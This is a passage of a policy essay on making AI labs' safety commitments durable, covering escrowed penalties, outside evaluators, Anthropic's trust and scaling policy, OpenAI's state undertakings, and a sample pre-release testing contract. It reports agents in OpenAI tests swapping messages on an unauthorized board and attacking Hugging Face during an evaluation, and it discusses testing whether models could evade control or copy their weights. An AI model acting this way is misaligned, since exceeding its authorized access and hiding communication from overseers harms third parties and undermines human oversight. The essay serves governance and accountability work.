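Government orders need a different rule from Enel's. Enel could afford to pay for a missed target that governments had helped cause, because the payment was small. If a lab stood to lose $1 billion whenever officials compelled it to drop a safeguard, a hostile administration could make it forfeit the money by issuing an order. A better rule would keep the escrow locked while a binding order makes compliance illegal, and restore the duty the day the order ends. Pressure short of an order, such as a phone call or a lost contract, shouldn't excuse the lab.

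A lab would still break its promise under enough pressure. If it faced losses as large as those Anthropic feared in the Pentagon dispute, it would give up the $1 billion in escrow to avoid them. But it would have to pay that penalty publicly, whereas the banks only had to send an email to abandon their promises.

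## Giving outsiders the power to check and enforce

The evaluator in the safety bond needs access to the lab and the right to publish what it finds. Even with both, it can make a release expensive but can't prevent one. METR had even less power in August 2026, when it studied Anthropic's private figures on the pace of AI research. It published its disagreement but had no say in what Anthropic did next. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told it in May 2026 that agents in OpenAI's tests were swapping messages on an unauthorized board.

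Outsiders can be given the power to see what a lab does, to object to it in public or to stop it, and labs have granted these powers separately. None of the arrangements in the table needs a federal official to work.

| Arrangement | Main power | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Known use against management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviews | See and object | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Nobody outside, except over false statements | METR's published disagreement |
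| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | See | Anthropic | Nobody outside | None |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | See and object, inside the company | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Some employees, under whistleblower law | None made public |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | See | Probably Anthropic alone | Probably nobody outside | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Stop, through directors | The trust and shareholders, by large majorities | The company and some large shareholders | None |
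| Anthropic's public benefit status | Object, in court | The board and shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | None |
| OpenAI's undertakings to two states | Stop | OpenAI and California together, though OpenAI can change some details alone | The two attorneys general | Two formal requests to delay a model |

### Reports, reviewers and evaluators

Under version 3 of its RSP, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. In it, the company has to explain how dangerous the models are, which safeguards are in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and decide whether to go ahead before the report goes to the board and the trust.

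Anthropic can leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, but since July it has had to acknowledge each omission. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it.

An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review for any reason, and it must approve the reviewers. This matters because Williams and Freund had criticized version 3.0 for its very narrow triggers and for leaving Anthropic to grade "its own homework".

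The compulsory review still has a gap. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, it relied partly on models it expected to build, so it could argue that it has crossed the threshold but has no model that requires a review. So far it has been more open than that argument would require, since METR's August review took place when Anthropic believed it was still below the threshold.

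Reviewers' criticism may also come too late to affect a decision. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment, so their comments may appear five weeks after management has decided. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, which includes a model's size, cost and design. If the worrying fact is confidential, a reviewer can say that the missing passage matters but not what it said.

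A reviewer also depends heavily on what the company shares. For an earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This is good access, but a reviewer may still miss problems it doesn't think to ask about.

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. With access like an employee's, they could read an internal discussion that nobody thought to include in a report. In the fall of 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and by November the evaluators had started work. At OpenAI, someone with that access might have noticed the agents' message board in May and asked more questions than the staff did.

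Outsiders' trust in these evaluators should depend on who employs and pays them, who can dismiss them, and what they may publish. The RSP doesn't mention embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without amending the policy. Its rules for reviewers of Risk Reports would be a good start for rules on embedded evaluators. A reviewing organization can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. But the RSP has no rule about who pays a reviewer or who can end a review early.

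Those two terms would be cheap to fix. Ten evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which Anthropic earned about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could pay an outside employer several years in advance and let only the trust withdraw an evaluator's access. An evaluator who lost access should be free to say so, which would warn outsiders even if confidentiality rules kept the reasons secret.

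### Goals and complaints

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. Another is for the company's own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

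The goals aren't binding. Anthropic grades its own progress and may revise the list, though it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. It must discuss any changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, and it keeps old versions of the Roadmap online, so anyone can see which goals it has changed or dropped. The bug bounty goal is fairly easy to grade because it has a baseline, although Anthropic holds the figures for both sides of the comparison. A goal such as performing "systematic alignment assessments" is much easier to grade generously.

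Once a year Anthropic is supposed to hire a third party to check whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. This reviewer might notice that Anthropic had failed to publish a Roadmap update, but wouldn't judge whether the Roadmap's goals were too easy.

Employees may know about a problem long before any reviewer does. Under the RSP, they can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work for that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate every report and protect whoever made it, and it updates the board every quarter.

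Anthropic's internal process for reporting breaches covers more people than California's whistleblower law, which protects only certain safety staff. But if Anthropic confirms a serious breach, it must tell the board and only "may" tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise may be more useful to outsiders than the internal process, because it lets an employee object publicly when the board does nothing.

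### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop company decisions, but mostly indirectly. Its main power is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, who can then overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust more broadly as able to stop company decisions.

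The exception is the trust's veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing. But that veto comes from the RSP, which the board can amend without the trust's consent.

The trust has five seats. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. The other members are former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty in late October. The trustees choose their own successors, but Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks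 like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The November share offering gave the founders a counterweight in the form of a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them elect the other three directors. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

The trust also has less control over one of its four seats than over the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of one "designated" director, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

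In a serious dispute, then, the trust and the founders could each count on three directors, and the staff might decide who filled the last seat. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees might well side with the trust, since many joined for the company's safety work. But they also own shares, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

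The trust had an even simpler weakness before the offering. One of its board seats had been empty since May, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the company's charter, as it stood in early October, let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees would have had to fill their vacancy before their directors could outvote him.

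It is unclear how easily shareholders could weaken the trust. Under the October charter, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the trust agreement has its own rules. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the trust described a large majority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, with the required majority growing over time, and said that the company and some long-standing large stockholders could enforce the agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details and that stockholders could apparently override the trust or abolish it.

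If the founders' votes count toward that majority, outside investors can't abolish the trust without them. This protects the trustees from a hostile hedge fund, but much less from the founders, who run the company the trust is supposed to oversee.

Shareholders can also sue to enforce Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against its public purpose. Delaware law requires them to own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, 2% would have been $30 billion. Going public therefore lowered the threshold to $2 million, which a small investment fund or a group of wealthy critics could afford.

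Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts, and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. The public can't sue under this rule. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that benefit-corporation status doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders. A shareholder could also use the duty to complain that Anthropic had given up too much profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less because of the company's public purpose, so such complaints are at least as likely as complaints that Anthropic had neglected that purpose.

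### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI's history shows that a board with the legal power to stop a chief executive can still fail to do so. Its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the firing. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that guardians like this board harmed both the investors and the mission they were meant to protect.

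That lesson may be too broad. The directors asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader and barely explained why. If a committee instead asks for two more weeks of testing on one model, employees don't have to choose between their boss and the board, and the cost to investors is small.

OpenAI now has a committee with roughly that power. In October 2025 the company converted its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint every director. OpenAI made formal commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not block the conversion. These require directors to consider only the mission, not profit, in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's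 risk thresholds. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on safety.

Either attorney general is better placed to enforce these promises than a member of the public. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Under California's agreement, disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. Corporate and charity law are also mainly state law, so a new president has no direct way to release OpenAI from its promises.

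The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI ends only if both sides agree in writing, which makes it far more durable than a scaling policy. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which the memorandum protects, is less secure. The nonprofit's board alone decides whether to give up the shares that carry that control, and California is entitled to 21 days' notice of a change of control but can't veto it. The state would have to use that time to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

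OpenAI's wording on its safety committee is also ambiguous. The company promises that the committee will keep its power to halt releases, and in the next sentence promises advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the notice requirement would be pointless if the company couldn't make such changes.

The committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested model delays twice and met no resistance, and that at other times its requests for more data had slowed a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had criticized the restructuring, reported this testimony and called it encouraging, but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened. Still, the testimony is some evidence against the view of Weissman, a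 critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

The Hugging Face attack was a much harder test. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a security evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. A committee that only hears about models as they approach release may never learn of decisions like these. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

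Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The two boards also overlap almost completely. OpenAI had a year to add a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote at them.

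### Who would hold firm

Evaluators can lose access if they annoy a lab. The RSP rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so one that got 90% of its income from them would still qualify. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should help it survive a quarrel with any one lab. But evaluators still need labs to give them access, and one that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A lab should therefore grant access for a fixed term of several years.

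An evaluator with large government contracts might be just as reluctant to contradict an agency. Government secrecy and export rules can also restrict what any evaluator sees, because Anthropic may remove material from its Risk Reports, even from the reviewers' copy, if the law forbids sharing it.

State officials face other pressures. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, and a new one could agree to end the undertakings or choose not to enforce them. California also has money at stake. Its memorandum with OpenAI begins with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in the state. An attorney general who forced the company to hold back its best model might have to explain lost jobs at the next election. California still sued OpenAI in November 2026, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was public, so suing was probably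 easier to defend politically than staying silent.

Shareholders usually have the strongest reasons to oppose a costly safeguard, and the nonprofit is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 5%, the nonprofit would have about $10 billion less to give away. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, which is an advantage of the trust even though its powers are less direct.

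None of these enforcers is dependable alone, but a lab would find it hard to win over all of them. A threat to cancel federal contracts could frighten an evaluator but would hardly affect a trustee, and an election can replace an attorney general but not a shareholder with $2 million in stock. If four enforcers each have a 30% chance of acting against a serious breach and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In the starting example for C ≤ R + qF + H, the lab keeps its promise if the chance of enforcement, q, is above about 42%, so these four enforcers would be enough, provided any one of them could impose the full penalty.

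Four enforcers wouldn't be enough if they all got their information from the lab. If the facts came out only half the time, the chance that any of them acted would fall to 38%, and the lab would break its promise. Adding a fifth enforcer of the same kind would raise that chance only to about 42%, barely enough to matter. Giving one embedded evaluator the right to report directly to the trustees and the attorneys general would probably help more.

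Letting more people stop a lab is also risky, because any of them could be mistaken or acting for political reasons. Letting them see information or raise objections is less risky, since a foolish objection does little harm. A lab could therefore share information with many outsiders, let several of them demand a short delay, and leave the decision on a longer halt to a body like OpenAI's committee, whose members have a legal duty to the mission.

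## Drafting a commitment: a worked example

The example commitment is that an outside team will test each new frontier model before release. Labs already arrange these tests. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A lab that promised to keep arranging such tests would give up little today. Whether the promise would survive the next policy shift depends heavily on its wording.

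All the sample wording below is the author's own illustration, and no lab has adopted it.

### One promise, three texts

As a public pledge, the promise might read:

> We will give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to every new frontier model so that it can test the model before release.

As a clause in a scaling policy:

> Before we release a new frontier model, CAISI or a comparable outside team will test it for dangerous capabilities. The chief executive will consider the results before approving the release.

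And as a contract with a private testing body, which the lab pays $2 million per model:

> The Company shall give the Tester full access to each new frontier model at least 21 days before release. The Tester shall run the tests that CAISI recommends and may publish its findings. If the Company withholds access, the Tester may ask a court to delay the release.

The contract is the most specific of the three, but even it doesn't let the tester forbid a release.

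Labs tend to promise less once someone can sue them for breaking a promise. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than the pledge.

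The right to publish needs more detail than the sample gives it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers about the removal. Three weeks before METR published that assessment, Anthropic had announced narrower redaction rights for the work of six METR researchers it was embedding. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication and can require redactions only in predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may also say publicly whether it agrees with a redaction. A testing contract should copy these narrower terms.

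### The first drafts under four policy shifts

| | Public pledge | Scaling policy | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does it still bind if CAISI closes?* | No, because the promised tester is gone | Yes, with a tester the lab chooses | Yes, but the two sides may dispute which tests apply |
| *If the government penalizes outside testing?* | Only until the lab withdraws it | Only until the board amends it | Yes, unless both sides agree to end it |
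| *If an order forbids release?* | Yes, but no test is due yet | Yes, but no test is due yet | Yes, but no test is due yet |
| *If an order forces immediate release?* | No, the order prevails | No, the order prevails | No, and it doesn't provide for a later test |
| *If a new law requires a different test?* | Doubtful, since the lab can treat the law as a replacement | Only until the board amends it | Yes, alongside the legal test |
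| *Who could act on a breach?* | An attorney general, if the pledge misled customers | California's attorney general, if the clause is part of the lab's SB 53 framework | The tester |
| *What would the lab owe?* | Nothing under the pledge itself | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2 million, and perhaps a delay |

If CAISI closed, the lab could drop its testing and still claim to have kept the pledge. The scaling policy does better because it allows for "a comparable outside team". The contract relies on a government document, which was also the truck makers' mistake. If CAISI stopped updating its recommendations, the lab could argue that the tester had no current tests to run.

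A government could also penalize a lab for working with a particular evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement long interested in AI risk. An administration that agreed with these critics might refuse to buy from labs that gave those evaluators access.

The contract would still bind the lab in that case, but a breach would be cheap. If a new model added a fifth to Anthropic's revenue, as in the safety bond example, waiting 21 days would cost about $750 million. Testing can overlap with the lab's other preparations, so the true cost would be lower, but probably still far above the $2 million fee. The contract therefore depends on a court ordering the delay. A judge might refuse if the tester had lost only its fee, so money in escrow would be more dependable.

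An order forbidding release causes trouble mainly when it ends. By then the lab may have changed the model's safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but could still argue that the model isn't "new" and needs no further test. A new law causes trouble if it covers less than the lab's commitment. For example, a lab might drop its tests for biological weapons because Congress required only tests for hacking.

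### Rewriting the contract

Seven drafting devices would fix most of these faults, though each has a cost and can backfire.

**Leave out agencies and orders.** The contract should describe the danger and let the tester decide how to measure it.

> The Tester shall investigate whether the model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, could carry out a serious cyberattack, or could evade human control. The Tester shall choose the methods. "Release" includes large-scale autonomous use inside the Company.

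The last sentence is there because testing before public release can come too late. METR made that argument in January 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections. Because the wording is general, the promise could survive the closure of any one agency. But a lab might also be able to satisfy such wording by writing to an office that doesn't know what to do with the information. The sample contract reduces this problem by naming the tester, which is a party to the contract.

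A lab might prefer to name a fixed test so that everyone knows what passing means, but such a test can quickly become outdated. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, described a set of AI research tasks that METR had designed to take human experts eight hours. Models already did about as well as the experts had in their first two hours, and Painter, then METR's policy director, warned that models might soon master the full tasks. A contract that treated failure on those tasks as proof of safety would soon have had no useful test. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping prespecified tests in 2024, writing that they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

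Leaving the methods open may lead the two sides to disagree about what the results mean. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the developer makes a specific safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. For instance, a lab might claim that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to copy its own weights. The evaluator could change its methods every month and still test the same claim.

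**Name a fallback tester.**

> If the Tester cannot or will not test a model, the Reserve Tester shall replace the Tester within seven days. The Company shall not pressure the Tester to withdraw.

Some labs already work with several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others. But an administration hostile to outside testing could pressure the main tester and the reserve at once, so the two should have different funders and political connections. A foreign tester would be harder for Washington to pressure, but an export order like the one in June 2026 could bar it from seeing the model.

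The lab has to pay the reserve tester to be ready, which includes having security measures in place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models and access only for the researchers directly involved. A new tester couldn't set up a system like this in a week.

If the fallback tester is more lenient than the first, the lab gains by driving the first one away. Having the lab pay for the testing makes this problem worse. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding suits this contract best, because a new administration could cut off government money.

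**Give notice before weakening anything.**

> The Company shall publish any change that weakens a duty at least 90 days before the change takes effect. The change shall not apply to a model already in training.

Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version of its scaling policy, which makes changes easy to find, but it can publish the comparison on the day the changes take effect. A 90-day notice period would have outlasted the government's policy swing of May and June 2026, from the shelved executive order to the end of the export directive. If a lab weakened its promise in response to a policy shift, the government might reverse the shift before the weaker promise took effect.

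The drawback is three more months under a duty that may no longer make sense, which could be dangerous in an emergency. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If attackers broke into a tester's systems while it was examining an unreleased model, the lab would need to cut off access within minutes, so the contract also needs an emergency exit.

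**Make strengthening easier than weakening.**

> The Company may add to its duties at any time. It may reduce them only with the written consent of the Tester and of the customer named in the appendix.

Anthropic's scaling policy uses the same procedure for both kinds of change. Changing a contract already requires the other side's consent, but a tester that wants more work from the lab may consent too easily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. Requiring a customer's consent as well makes it harder for the lab and the tester to agree to weaken the contract.

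The rule is likely to cause disputes over whether a change weakens a duty, which could happen if the tester replaces an old test with a harder but shorter one. The rule can also discourage experiments, because a lab may not try a new safeguard that it can't easily drop. To avoid this, a lab that wanted to try 30 days of testing instead of 21 could call the change a trial that ends after six months unless the lab makes it permanent.

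**Keep the rest alive if one part fails.** A *severability* clause lets the remainder of a contract stand when a court strikes down one term. This version also covers government orders:

> If a law or binding order makes part of this agreement illegal, the rest stays in force, and the Company shall do whatever lawfully comes closest to the suspended duty. When the order ends, the duty resumes. Before restoring a withdrawn model, the Company shall give the Tester seven days' access to it.

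If an order barred foreign nationals from a model, the tester's American staff could continue testing. If an order forced an immediate release, the tester would start work as soon as the order allowed. This arrangement costs the lab up to another week of revenue from a withdrawn model.

Severability can leave a contract that neither side would have signed. If a court upheld the tester's access but struck down its right to publish, the lab could go on advertising independent tests whose results the public never saw. To prevent this, the contract should bar the lab from mentioning the tests in its marketing while the tester can't publish.

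**Require written reasons for an exit.**

> The Company may suspend this agreement for up to 14 days if waiting would put people in serious danger or if attackers have compromised the Tester. It shall give the Tester and the Reserve Tester its reasons in writing the same day and publish them within 30 days.

METR's early proposal for scaling policies had a similar exit for a lab that believed stopping would make the world less safe. According to Painter, the lab would notify the authorities, call for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was imminent. METR's arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 was much looser, because any of the four could withdraw without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledges that the exercise was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

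Written reasons take management time and may give a future plaintiff evidence. They can also help attackers if a lab publicly explains that it released a model early to fix a flaw others haven't yet repaired. The 30-day gap allows time for repairs. Some flaws take longer, so the reserve tester should be able to approve one extension.

**Set an expiry date that forces a decision.**

> This agreement ends on June 30, 2028. By March 31, 2028, the parties shall publish either a renewal or their reasons for not renewing. The duties continue for every model whose training began before the agreement ended.

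Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's pledge as permanent access, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. If Gyges is right, outsiders can rely more on an eighteen-month contract that the lab can't cancel than on permanent access that it can revoke, even though the open-ended promise sounds stronger.

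Deadlines also make a lab account for what it has done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants by January 1, 2027. The company declared the goal complete on October 6 and moved it to an archive with a description of the comparison.

Renewing the contract means negotiating again, and the lab may have less reason to agree the second time. For example, a two-year contract signed in January 2027 would expire in January 2029, when a new president takes office and labs will be trying hard to please the incoming administration. The sample contract therefore ends in June 2028, before the election. The lab could still refuse to renew, and would then owe the public only an explanation.

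### The three texts after the rewrite

The new contract would survive the closure of CAISI, and it states what happens during and after an order. A new law could add a test but wouldn't replace the contract's own. The contract is weakest when the government punishes the lab for testing, because none of the seven devices reduces that punishment. Notice and the second signature would slow the lab in backing out, but a lab facing large enough losses would break the contract and pay.

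The pledge can now be short:

> Until June 30, 2028, we are under contract to give an outside team at least 21 days with each new frontier model before release. The full contract is on this page.

Because this is a statement of fact and not an aspiration, an attorney general could more easily prove deception if it were false.

The scaling policy should refer to the contract too:

> We will test every new frontier model under a contract at least as strict as the one we published in January 2027.

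If the lab includes that sentence in its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general can act on a breach even if the tester is afraid to sue. The lab's board could still delete the sentence from the framework, but that wouldn't end the contract.
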